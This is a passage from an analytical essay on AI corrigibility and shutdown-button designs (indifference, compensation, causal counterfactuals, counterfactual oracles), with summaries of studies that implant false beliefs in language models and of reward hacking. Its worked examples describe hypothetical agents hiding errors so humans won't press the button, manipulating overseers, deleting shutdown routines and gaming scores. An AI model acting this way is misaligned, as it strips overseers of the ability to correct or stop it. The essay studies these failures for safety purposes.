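A much smaller prior gives only a little more protection, since an agent that starts at one in a trillion reaches even odds after 40 observations.

Real evidence may be weaker than this. In the earlier example, the button goes down with probability 0.58 if the agent reports its errors and 0.18 if it hides them. Suppose the agent does each half the time, and compares this hypothesis with one on which the button goes down with probability 0.38 whatever it does. When the agent reports its errors, the button going down multiplies the odds of influence by 0.58/0.38, or about 1.5, and the button staying up multiplies them by 0.42/0.62, or about 0.7. On average, each occasion multiplies the odds by around 1.09, so an agent that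 starts at one in a million needs about 160 occasions to reach even odds. An agent that always reported its errors would get no evidence of this kind, because a button that goes down 58% of the time fits influence and a fixed probability of 0.58 equally well. But it could still infer its influence from what it knows about people.

### What the agent would believe instead

An agent that has ruled out its influence still has to explain what it sees. Economists say that such an agent has a misspecified model, meaning that the truth isn't among the hypotheses it considers. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) show that the agent ends up believing whichever of its hypotheses is closest to the truth. They draw on earlier work in statistics, including a 1966 paper by Berk.

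They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To calculate it, one divides the true probability of each observation by the probability that the hypothesis gives it, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over the observations that the agent will really make. The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives all of these observations their true probabilities, and positive otherwise. Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses with divergences K₁ and K₂. After t observations, the odds of the first against the second are roughly

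original odds × e^(t × (K₂ − K₁))

If the first hypothesis is even slightly closer to the truth than the second, its odds grow exponentially, and the agent eventually gives the second no weight. This holds whether or not the first hypothesis is true.

For example, suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, that whatever the agent does, the button goes down 40% of the time, or that it goes down 50% of the time. If the agent reports its errors half the time, the difference in divergence is about 0.028. After 500 occasions, the agent will typically favor the 40% hypothesis by more than a million to one, although that hypothesis is also false.

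If the agent considers every fixed probability, it will settle on 0.38, the average of 0.58 and 0.18. But if it starts reporting its errors 90% of the time, it will settle on 0.54. So its estimate of what the humans will do depends on its own behavior, and it can't recognize this.

Esponda and Pouzo give an example in which such a belief never lets the agent settle down. A monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and considers only demand curves that are slightly wrong. If it always charges 10, its sales lead it to beliefs on which 2 would be better. If it always charges 2, they lead it to beliefs on which 10 would be better. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 on 35 occasions out of 36 and 10 on the other. (They prove that if an agent's behavior settles down, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind. They don't prove that it always settles down.)

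In another of their examples, an agent believes it has an influence that it lacks, which is the reverse of the mistake that designers want. An instructor praises or criticizes each student after a first attempt at a task. Her feedback has no effect on the second attempt, and the two scores are independent. But she assumes that a student's second score equals the first score, plus some effect of her feedback, plus noise. Suppose she criticizes everyone below average. These students average about 0.8 standard deviations below the mean on the first attempt and exactly the mean on the second, so she concludes that criticism raises their scores by 0.8 standard deviations. By the same reasoning, praise seems to lower scores by the same amount, so she becomes more critical, and the new data also support her mistaken belief. If she holds back only because criticizing good work harms her reputation,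 and that harm shrinks towards zero, she ends up criticizing everyone.

So an agent can go on learning from its own actions and be permanently wrong about what they do, but this doesn't always make its choices worse. Esponda and Pouzo also consider somebody who chooses how hard to work under a progressive income tax. If the tax on an income z is 0.1z², and an effort of x brings in an average income of x and costs x²/2, the best effort is 0.83. A worker who thinks that the tax is a fixed proportion of income will look at their average rate, underestimate the tax on extra income, and choose 0.91. A worker who thinks that the tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed proportion of income is also wrong, but will correctly estimate the tax on extra income at the income they earn, and so will choose 0.83.

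This matters for the flat-earth argument, which assumes that a false belief will show up as a failure. Suppose the agent may believe in a common cause, some feature of its circumstances that makes it report its errors and also makes people press the button. It can then correctly give a press a probability of 58% when it reports its errors and 18% when it doesn't, while denying that reporting causes presses. If it tested this by tossing a coin to decide whether to report its errors, the pattern would continue, and it would have to suppose that the common cause controlled the coin too. A zero prior allows this, but an agent that reasoned this way about everything would be hopeless at science.

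Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably deny that a superintelligent agent would work from a fixed list of hypotheses. A strict Bayesian compares its hypotheses only with one another and never checks whether all of them are bad. A scientist who predicted 38% in every case, and then saw 58% in some and 18% in others, would look for a new hypothesis. Esponda and Pouzo note that their instructor would learn that her feedback has no effect if she used a slightly wider model, in which first scores needn't carry over to second ones. If an agent can widen its own models like this, it will treat its influence as zero only until it notices that those models fit badly.

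Training can also change a prior of zero. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky says that when a belief is wrong, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and that training corrects a broken method of updating beliefs in the same way. Bayes' rule cannot change a prior of zero, but a training process that rewrites whatever causes bad predictions can. Economists have begun to study a related question about people. Most earlier papers took misspecified models as given, while *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) examines when such models would take hold in a rational society, by comparing the actual payoffs of people with different models.

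If an agent never trains on cases where its influence makes a difference, a false belief about that influence causes no errors for training to correct. But the belief could easily cause errors later, when the agent starts working among people who react to it.

### Whether the agent would keep its own rule

Yudkowsky and Soares have a second form of the argument that doesn't rely on false beliefs. They say that a smart AI is as hard to make bad at steering, or achieving its goals, as it is to make bad at prediction. An AI that lets humans change its goals is worse at achieving the goals it has, so a tendency to allow this would be as fragile as a belief in a flat Earth. Their example is an AI that saves merchants money by cutting an unnecessary middleman out of a delivery network. To do this, it needs a general ability to spot obstacles and get around them. If its overseers are slowing it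 down, it will use the same ability to find ways around them. Developers could train it to dislike doing anything its operators would frown at, but such actions would still often work.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky compares this kind of training to getting a system that has learned general arithmetic to say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. He thinks developers might succeed on the problems they train it on, but he expects the system to give the right answer to problems far outside that range.

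The same list contains a reason to doubt that the two forms of the argument are equally strong. Yudkowsky says there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, but many different sets of goals are stable under reflection, and nothing in the world corrects an agent for having one set instead of another. An agent that doesn't care about its button makes no wrong predictions as a result, so the steering argument works only if the agent's existing values would make it want to care.

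Armstrong's default-policy agent pursues whatever goal the humans would have chosen if it had done nothing. It is a useful test because it would change its own way of deciding if it could. Armstrong says in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* that compensating rewards could make it reflectively stable. He doesn't work out what the agent would change or how the rewards would work, but one can work out both using the paper that names its goal.

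Suppose the AI can see what the paper says now, and that the paper is equally likely to name u or v. The AI has useful work to do in the next hour, but the work will upset the humans as a side effect. In 40% of the cases where the paper says u, they will cross it out and write v. After the hour, the AI's future self will pursue whichever goal the paper names. Fully pursuing the goal that the humans would have chosen is worth 10, and pursuing the other goal is worth nothing. The AI can leave its future self as it is, or change it in one of two ways.

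| What the future self does | Value if humans would have chosen u | Value if humans would have chosen v | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the paper as it reads in an hour | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Pursues what the humans would have chosen | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Writes "v" on the paper and pursues v | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The last row shows what an ordinary maximiser would do if v were slightly easier to achieve. Given its present values, the AI has strong reason not to become such a maximiser. So if the steering argument is that this agent would abandon its indifference and start controlling the humans' choice, the argument is wrong.

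But the AI does want to move from the first row to the second, and will accept a loss of up to 2 to do so. The change would make its future self ignore the humans' new instruction, because they gave it in reaction to the AI's own behavior. Many people would consider that instruction the most important one to obey. The AI would therefore drop the rule that gives humans actual control, in order to keep following a choice they no longer stand by.

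Compensation can remove the AI's motive to change its future self. Suppose the AI receives 10, the amount it has lost by its own standards, whenever its future self pursues v in a case where the humans would have chosen u. This happens in 20% of cases, so the compensation adds 2 on average, and the first row is now worth 10 as well. If changing its future self has any downside, the AI will leave it unchanged.

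The payments also remove the agent's slight reluctance to interfere, which designers might have liked. In Armstrong's lottery, the default-policy agent slightly preferred leaving the humans alone over carrying out the devious plan, but only because its future self would sometimes pursue the wrong goal. Compensating the agent for this makes the two plans worth the same to it. The agent is also only just stable, since it gains nothing by keeping the payments in place, a weakness that Armstrong and O'Rourke noticed in their wristband robot.

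Taylor's agent with the hidden die needs no payments, because its utility function over the outcome and the die never changes, so its future self will want exactly what it wants now. It has no reason to adopt a rule that accounts for its influence over the button, because that influence makes no difference in the cases it cares about, where a hidden mechanism has taken over the button. But the die is nearly always blank, and the agent would not object to a successor that could see the die and did something completely different whenever it was blank.

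The steering argument is stronger against systems that nobody has designed in this way. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that developers can reward the behavior they see but have no general method for putting a particular property inside a system. If they train an AI to want results and then train it to avoid the button, its lack of interest in the button might be part of what it wants or a habit that interferes with what it wants. Its behavior in training may look the same in either case, but a capable agent has good reason to drop such a habit. The calculations about Armstrong's and Taylor's agents assume that the designers have solved this problem and that the agent has the values they wrote down.

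### Implanting false beliefs in language models

Researchers have recently tried to give language models false beliefs, which offers a partial test of the flat-earth argument. They usually use synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a false claim for granted. The researchers train a second model on these documents, much as they would on ordinary text. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses this method to ask whether a model trained to believe that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 would also change its confidence that astronomy textbooks will need updating in 2026. This is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's question, since they expect a false belief to fail because of its connections to other beliefs.

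In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this with putting the claim in the model's instructions as persuasively as possible, and with editing the model's internal numbers directly. They then checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true claims.

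Claims implanted with documents affected how models handled other tasks. A model that had learned that people bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F applied this when writing oven software and when estimating a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. A belief about gravity affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Claims in the instructions also affected other tasks, but models abandoned them when challenged. Direct editing did badly on most of the tests.

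Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them that somebody had just trained them on something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a text that assumed the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. In a separate test, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. This test used a smaller model with 20 false claims and 20 true ones implanted at once.

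| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Could the probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group | Mostly held | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour | Mostly held | In two cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Yes |
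| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Yes |

The model with the false belief about gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticize a text that relied on it. Slocum and colleagues warn that a probe can detect a false claim even when the model believes it, because the probe may be responding to a quirk in the synthetic documents. They also worry that an intelligent model that knew about the method could use such quirks to work out which of its beliefs are false.

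These results fit the flat-earth argument in one respect. The beliefs that failed to hold were the ones that contradicted the most of what the model had already learned, and a flat Earth would be among the most blatant errors. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect better thinking to expose a false belief, and the results count against this. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, and made it think for longer before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words). This made almost no difference. The model's reasoning sometimes mentioned and weighed the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F. They also found some evidence that the method works better on larger models. However, all these models are far from superintelligent, and they were reasoning about what they had read, without any new observations of the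 world.

Whether these findings apply to beliefs about influence depends on the wording of the false belief. "Nothing you do affects whether people switch you off" contradicts much of what a model has learned about people and machines, so it is probably like the inverse cube law. "A timer will press the button at noon, and nobody can reach it" is more like the claim about Indonesia, because it contradicts almost nothing in the training data. It would affect the agent's plans in much the same way as the first belief. But an agent that works in the same building could inspect the timer and discover that the belief is false.

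### False beliefs about the model's own situation

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, come closer to the case of influence. One of their reasons for wanting models with false beliefs is to stop them from realizing they are being tested. To avoid training a new model for every claim, they trained one model to believe whatever claim appears inside a special tag in its instructions. They generated about 10,000 false claims, wrote documents for each, and put the matching claim in the tag before every document. They then gave the model claims it hadn't seen in training, and counted it as believing a claim only if it acted on the claim without mentioning where the claim came from, even in its reasoning.

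On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B model believed the claim 9% of the time by this measure. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user asked the trained model to reconsider and then said that authoritative sources stated the opposite, it gave up the claim more often than models that Sutradhar and Roger had trained on that one claim. Blatant errors were again among the hardest to maintain.

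They also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. When the tag contained a falsehood, the tool produced many words like "false" and "wrong" for the original model but not for the trained one, which suggests that the trained model wasn't just pretending to believe the tag. In a further round of training, they rewarded the model for never mentioning the tag, and this raised its score on some tests. They point out that the model may only have learned not to mention the tag, which would raise its score without making it believe what the tag said.

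Some of the claims in their preliminary tests concerned the model's own situation, such as whether it was being tested. Putting these claims in the tag had no clear advantage over stating them in the model's ordinary instructions. Sutradhar and Roger measured only whether these claims changed the model's behavior. They explicitly don't say that the model believed them, because a model that merely went along with them would behave the same way. They add that beliefs may be harder to implant in more capable models, which have firmer prior knowledge and are better at noticing a conflict with it. This is the opposite of the trend that Slocum and colleagues saw. Both studies used models that are small or medium-sized by current standards, so neither trend is much evidence about a superintelligent one.

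An implanted belief can also pass all the behavioral tests without having the effect researchers wanted. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for example by making a program exit before its tests can run. Models that learn to do this often become worse behaved in general, but this mostly doesn't happen if their instructions during training say that reward hacking is acceptable. Jose and Stastny asked whether a belief implanted beforehand would work as well as an instruction.

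Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model appeared to accept this. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks. They then trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that hacking was the way to pass. The implanted belief seems to have increased misbehavior. On an average of ten measures of misbehavior, models with the belief scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four training runs, while ordinary models that had learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five.

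The method did work when the documents created a new association. Jose and Stastny trained another model on documents linking reward hacking with particular ethical opinions, and the model adopted those opinions when it learned to hack. They conclude that implanted documents can add an association the model lacks, but have trouble overriding one it already has. The comparison with influence is loose, because whether reward hacking is acceptable is partly a question of values. But a model trained on a lot of text about people and machines already associates what a machine does with whether people switch it off. A belief that it has no influence would have to override that association, and keep overriding it while the model learned from people's responses.

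## The view that such an agent is consistent but acts badly

An agent can have accurate beliefs about its influence, follow its rule for ignoring that influence without inconsistency, and still do things that nobody wants. Taylor raised this objection to the causal counterfactual, in which a hidden die very occasionally takes over the shutdown button and the agent cares only about those occasions. She argues that such an agent will accept terrible bets and manipulate people who might want to switch it off, even though the design was meant to prevent that manipulation.

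### Selling a ticket that nearly always pays

Suppose a human is equally likely to want the button up or down, and the button always does what she wants unless a mechanism overrides her. The agent owns a ticket that pays 1 if the button ends up where she wanted it. Because the mechanisms hardly ever act, the ticket is worth almost 1. Somebody offers the agent 0.6 for it. (Assume that money is equally useful for both of the agent's goals.)

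The agent considers only the cases where a mechanism acts. If one holds the button up, there is a 50% chance that the human wanted it up, and if one pushes it down, there is a 50% chance that she wanted it down. With a weight of one half on each position of the button, the agent values the ticket at

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

So it sells. If each mechanism acts with probability ε, the possible results are as follows.

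| | Real probability | Weight in the agent's plans | Profit from selling at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism acts, so the ticket pays | 1 − 2ε | 0 | −0.4 |
| A mechanism acts and the ticket pays anyway | ε | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| A mechanism acts and the ticket doesn't pay | ε | 0.5 | +0.6 |

The agent plans as if the sale makes an average profit of 0.1, but the sale actually loses almost exactly 0.4 on average. After a thousand such sales, the agent will almost certainly be about 400 poorer. It can predict this, but the loss nearly always occurs in cases to which it gives no weight.

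Designers can reduce the error by matching the weights to the real odds of a press. If the human wants the button down only 10% of the time, and the agent gives a press a weight of 0.1, it values the ticket at 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is closer to 1, but a buyer can still profit by offering 0.83. The agent would also pay up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for a nearly worthless ticket that pays 1 if the button goes down when the human wanted it up.

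If somebody were going to reveal the die later, the agent would accept even worse terms. It would promise to hand over everything it owned if the die was blank, in return for a penny if it wasn't.

Philosophers often test whether an agent is coherent by asking if a bookmaker could sell it a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Taylor's agent passes this test. By Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem about disbelief, it makes the same choices as an ordinary maximiser that is certain the die isn't blank, and nobody can sell a Dutch book to an ordinary maximiser with consistent probabilities. Any set of bets the agent accepts must do at least as well as refusing them, on average, in the cases it cares about. The fixed-probability counterfactual is harder to defend because it doesn't correspond to any real utility function, which is why it leads to the lottery problem.

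Coherence is therefore a rather weak reassurance. An agent's choices can fit together without the agent caring about the circumstances its owners will almost certainly face. The owners lose 400 even if the agent has made no mistake by its own standards.

Forbidding the agent to gamble would not solve the problem, because ordinary decisions can have the same structure as the ticket. Suppose the human announces that she will press the button at noon, and the agent is considering a job that will take until evening. The job is worth 10 if the button stays up, but if the agent has to shut down halfway through, it will leave a mess worth −8. A sensible agent would wait. Taylor's agent treats the button as unrelated to what the human intends, so it still gives each position a weight of one half. It values the job at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 and starts work.

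### Preparing for people who try something else

The agent plans for cases where people try to press the button but a mechanism keeps it from going down. These people would then try to stop the agent by other means (bombs, in Taylor's example), which would reduce how much of its normal goal it could achieve. The agent therefore has a reason to keep people from wanting to stop it. Taylor credits Yudkowsky with noticing this.

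The earlier agent that could report or hide its errors shows how strong this reason can be. The human wants to press the button with probability 0.6 if the agent reports its errors and 0.1 if it hides them. Suppose the agent's normal goal is worth 10 if nobody interferes, and that a human who finds the button jammed has an 80% chance of destroying the agent some other way, which leaves the goal worth nothing. With the button held up, the two actions are worth

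reporting: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 10 = 5.2

hiding: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 10 = 9.2

The agent will hide its errors if doing so makes no difference to it when the button is pressed. Hiding them also makes a real press much less likely. The agent has no interest in the button itself but a strong interest in whether people want to press it, and the effect on those people is much the same as if it cared about the button.

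The opposite can happen when a mechanism pushes the button down. People who wanted the agent to keep working may try to restart it, and if the agent's goal after a press is to stay off, it would prefer that they want it off. The two motives could cancel out only by luck.

Taylor considers telling people not to use other means if the button fails, but rejects this as brittle and unrealistic. Such an instruction would also deprive them of a backup when they most needed one.

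The bad bets and the manipulation have the same cause. In the earlier ticket example, the human is equally likely to want either position.

| | Real probability | Probability in the agent's plans |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the button down, and it goes down | almost 0.5 | 0.25 |
| She wants it down, but it stays up | almost 0 | 0.25 |
| She wants it up, but it goes down | almost 0 | 0.25 |
| She wants it up, and it stays up | almost 0.5 | 0.25 |

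The agent is right about how often the human wants each position and how often the button is in each position. It is wrong only about how often each combination occurs. The ticket pays in the first and last rows, which together have a real probability of almost 1, but the agent plans as if that probability were 0.5. People resort to bombs in the second row, which hardly ever happens, but the agent plans as if it had a probability of 0.25.

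Arbital describes a similar suspicion about a related proposal by Chris Olah and Taylor, which also uses the do-operator. The agent might lose the correct correlation between the switch and everything else, and so give the actual world little or no probability and misbehave. Taylor would prefer a form of indifference that doesn't use causal counterfactuals, but isn't sure one exists.

### A button that nobody maintains

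An agent that gains nothing by preventing a press of its shutdown button also gains nothing by making a press possible. If fixing a loose wire in the button would use up the metal for one paperclip, an indifferent agent will make the paperclip instead. Soares and colleagues, however, say that a corrigible agent should tend to repair the button if it breaks, or at least tell its programmers, and should preserve their ability to shut it down as it modifies itself and builds other systems. Thorstad leaves these requirements out of his version of the shutdown problem, in which the agent need only shut down on request and not try to prevent the request.

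How much the agent neglects depends on its design. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, compare an agent that receives compensation for a press, as Armstrong first proposed, with one that uses the causal counterfactual. The compensated agent has no reason to maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down, as Arbital explains. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 100 without a press and 4 after one, so its compensation is 96. If it deletes its shutdown routine, a press will be disastrous, with a utility of −50, but the compensation will rise to 150. The total after a press is 100 either way, so the agent will delete the routine to free a little memory.

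The causal agent keeps the routine because it cares about the cases where a mechanism pushes the button down, and in those it wants to shut down properly. Carey and Everitt say that for the same reason it won't build subordinate agents that ignore shutdown. But it has no reason to maintain the connection between the human's hand and the button, because a mechanism has already made that connection irrelevant in every case it cares about. It also has no reason to give people the information they need to decide whether to press the button.

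The agent's behavior also depends on the formula for the compensation. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent, on shutdown, the utility it would otherwise have expected after reaching the situation where humans can press the button. If that utility is 5 and another route that avoids the button is worth 8, the agent will take the other route or turn itself into an agent that has no button.

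Designers can at least discourage tampering by making it consume resources. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a simulated agent that builds cars and can also press its own button or disable it. Compensation leaves the agent with nothing to gain from either action, so it does neither if tampering would reduce its output by even a few cars. But compensation doesn't cancel any separate reason the agent's normal goal gives it to touch the button, and the paper identifies silent disabling as the more dangerous result for most agents. It suggests building the button so that interfering with it takes substantial resources, and adding explicit rules against damaging it. A button built this way may also take more resources to repair.

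### Influence as a side effect

Even an agent with no interest in an event may change it while doing something else. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) discusses a system that chooses posts to show a user and earns a reward for each click. Its designers want it to choose posts that suit the user's interests, but not to change the user's opinions to make clicks easier to get. In the paper's diagram, arrows lead from the posts to the user's later opinions and from there to the clicks. This gives the system an "instrumental control incentive" on those opinions, meaning roughly that it could benefit from choosing how its posts affect them, even if the posts' other effects stayed the same. For instance, more emotional users may be easier to predict, so the system may choose posts that provoke strong emotions.

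They propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model predicts what the user would click on with their original opinions. The user's later opinions then don't affect the reward, so the incentive to change them disappears. They warn that the model's predictions must not reflect the effects of earlier posts, and suggest training it on posts that users see individually.

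An example of Holtman's shows what this can achieve. The system chooses a series of five posts, and the user leaves at the first one they don't want to open. The user opens each post about cats with probability 0.5. They open a first post about pandas with probability only 0.4, but it changes their opinion of pandas, and they will then open all the others. The average number of clicks for each series is

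cats: 0.5 + 0.5² + 0.5³ + 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

pandas, with the change of opinion: 0.4 × 5 = 2

pandas, with the original opinions: 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.66

A system rewarded for real clicks shows pandas, while the redesigned system, rewarded for the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, shows cats. But suppose the user would open a first panda post with probability 0.55. The predicted total for pandas is then about 1.16 clicks, so the redesigned system shows pandas too. It changes the user's opinion just as the manipulative system would, even though it didn't choose pandas for that reason. Holtman also points out that if every available post changes people's opinions, the system will change them whatever it chooses.

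Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out side effects of this kind. Carey and Everitt apply the same point to shutdown. In one of their examples, a human is equally likely to want an AI shut down or not. The AI can earn some reward by manipulating her in a way that may stop her from asking for shutdown when she wants it. This reward doesn't depend on her request. A causally indifferent AI manipulates her to get the reward, then obeys whatever she says. Her average utility is −1/4, whereas shutting the AI down would have given her 0. Carey and Everitt's proof that causal indifference makes an agent properly responsive to shutdown relies on the assumption that the agent will leave its overseer able to recognise when shutdown is needed.

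Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman found a less obvious way for the recommender's redesign to fail. They imagine a mobile game that matches new players with opponents and earns money by selling weapons. If a strong opponent beats a new player with a flashy, expensive mace, the player overrates the mace and buys one, although a cheap longsword is just as good. To remove the system's incentive to arrange such matches, the designers have it predict purchases as if the player still ranked the weapons as they did before the match. But the match also teaches the player how to use whichever weapon the opponent had.

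| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | How the player ranks the weapons | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | As before | Longsword |
| Mace | Maces | Mace first | Mace |
| Mace | Maces | As before | Never observed |

The redesigned system needs the last row but has no data for it. The purchases in the first two rows could depend on how players rank the weapons or on which weapon they know how to use, and both explanations fit all its data. If the system adopts the second explanation, it will predict that a player who has faced the mace buys one regardless of ranking, and it will keep arranging these matches as before.

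Finding a few real cases for the last row might not help much. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace because it looks good. A system that learned from such people would choose everyone's opponents based on a few artists.

Holtman replied that designers can treat the player's knowledge the same way as the ranking, and predict purchases as if neither had changed. He added that the system gets steadily worse at making money as they do this with more variables, until choosing opponents at random would be simpler.

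A die like Taylor's avoids the problem with the mace. Armstrong and Gorman note that a random future event has no connection with anything the agent can do now, so the agent can't substitute a related fact for it. But the same lack of connection means that the event is also unrelated to what the human wants, which is why Taylor's agent misjudges the ticket.

### Repairs that leave the bets accurate

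Armstrong has proposed two repairs that don't depend on rare events. Both keep the agent's probabilities for the button and the human the same, and adjust which goal it pursues afterwards.

He calls the simpler one translation. In the earlier case, an agent raises the chance of a press from 1/2 to 3/4. An ordinary agent that should pursue v after a press and u otherwise would then pursue v three times out of four. Under translation, the agent switches just enough cases from v back to u to restore the original odds.

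| | Ordinary agent | Agent with translation |
|---|---|---|
| Button down, pursues v | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Button down, pursues u | 0 | 1/4 |
| Button up, pursues u | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Total for v | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Total for u | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The agent knows that the button is still pressed three times out of four. But v and u each keep a total probability of one half, so the agent can't make either goal more likely by making a press more likely.

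The other repair, the corrected prior, is the method from the lottery example, which blended the goals to cancel any shift in the odds between them. It also suits an agent that gradually learns which goal it should have. Suppose the agent gives v a probability of 0.5, and an action will change that estimate to either 0.8 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the new estimates is 0.7, so the agent subtracts the shift of 0.2 from each, which leaves 0.6 and 0.4. The corrected estimates still differ, so the agent still learns from what it sees, but their average is 0.5 as before.

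Sometimes the subtraction gives an impossible estimate. In the translation example, the agent's estimate for v will be 1 if the button goes down and 0 if it doesn't. The shift is 1/4, so the corrected estimates would be 3/4 and −1/4. Armstrong then chooses the closest possible estimates that still have the right average. These are 2/3 and 0, which match the table, because 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. He also mentions a version that keeps the negative number. With that version, an agent in this example whose button had stayed up would give u a weight of 5/4 and v a weight of −1/4, so it would work slightly against the goal the humans hadn't chosen.

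Armstrong says that an agent with the corrected prior doesn't act as if anything unlikely were true, and that its bets will be accurate. This holds for the ticket, because the agent knows that the button nearly always does what the human wants, so it values the ticket at almost 1 and refuses the offer of 0.6. It also assigns a jammed button its real, tiny probability, so it no longer has a reason to spend much effort preparing for people with bombs.

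The correction makes the agent less obedient. In the translation example, the agent gives only two thirds of its weight to the goal the human chose by pressing the button. The correction also applies when the agent's influence is harmless. Suppose designers set the original chance of a press at 0.38, the average for an agent that is equally likely to report or hide its errors. If the agent honestly reports them, the chance rises to 0.58, and after a press it gives shutdown a weight of only 0.38/0.58, or about 0.66. People who pressed the button because of that report would find the agent only partly willing to stop. They might well try something else, which would give the agent a reason to manipulate them after all.

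Armstrong concedes part of this, namely that the agent's goal can drift away from the one humans want it to have as the corrections accumulate. He gives two reasons not to worry too much. The agent will usually earn more if the humans agree with its goal, so it has a reason not to push them away from that goal. And if it later manipulates them into agreeing, this will on average only undo its earlier manipulation.

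Agents can change what many households want while leaving the average the same. Suppose 100 households each have such an agent, and half want u and half want v. The agents persuade every household to ask for u, but the correction leaves each agent giving the two goals equal weight. Each agent then tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, persuades its household to ask for v. About 50 households now want each goal, as at the start, but only about half of the households want what they originally wanted.

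## The view that the lack of influence should be real whenever the agent is scored

Armstrong's repairs let the agent keep its influence and try to cancel the effects afterwards. Designers could instead make sure the agent has no influence in the cases where it earns a score. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) introduced the best-known design of this kind, the counterfactual oracle. An oracle here is an AI that can only answer questions.

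Even an AI confined in this way can affect the world through its answers. For example, if an oracle rewarded for accuracy forecasts that a company's shares will soon be worthless, investors may panic and make the forecast come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke model a worst case in which the oracle is superintelligent, at least one possible answer would lead its users to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward.

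### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

If the oracle always shut down before anyone read its answer, it would gain nothing by manipulating its readers, but also nothing by answering well. The counterfactual oracle has a reason to answer well because it occasionally earns a score for an answer that nobody will read.

1. Somebody asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer, o.
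2. A random event decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose the probability of erasure is 0.01.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer afterwards.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits until the real value of F is known and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward in step 4 follows a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the highest average reward for reporting one's honest average estimate. A common example is −(F − o)². The oracle's expected reward is then

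0.01 × E[−(F − o)² | erasure, o] + 0.99 × 0

The answer o appears twice in the first term. In the score it measures accuracy, and in the condition it allows for any effect that the answer has on F. But the answer could affect F only through its readers, and after an erasure it has none. So the condition can drop o, which leaves

0.01 × E[−(F − o)² | erasure]

The answer can affect readers only in the other 99% of cases, where the reward is zero whatever the answer is. So the oracle does best by reporting the average value of F in a world where nobody reads its answer.

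For example, suppose a company will make a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast, but a public forecast of 0 would ruin it, leaving a profit of 0. A forecast of 0 would be exactly right in the 99% of cases where people read it, but the oracle would get no reward for this. In the other 1%, the company makes 6, so a forecast of 0 scores −36 and a forecast of 6 scores 0. The oracle therefore prefers to forecast 6.

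The oracle can know all of this, including that people usually read its answers and that a forecast of 0 would ruin the company. It is like the refunded agent, with a refund of zero whenever there is no erasure. By the theorem about that agent, it gives the same answers as an oracle that is certain nobody will read them.

Taylor's hidden die also makes an agent care only about rare cases, but in those cases a shutdown button has failed and people may resort to bombs. People are likely to react more calmly in the cases the oracle cares about, where an answer is missing.

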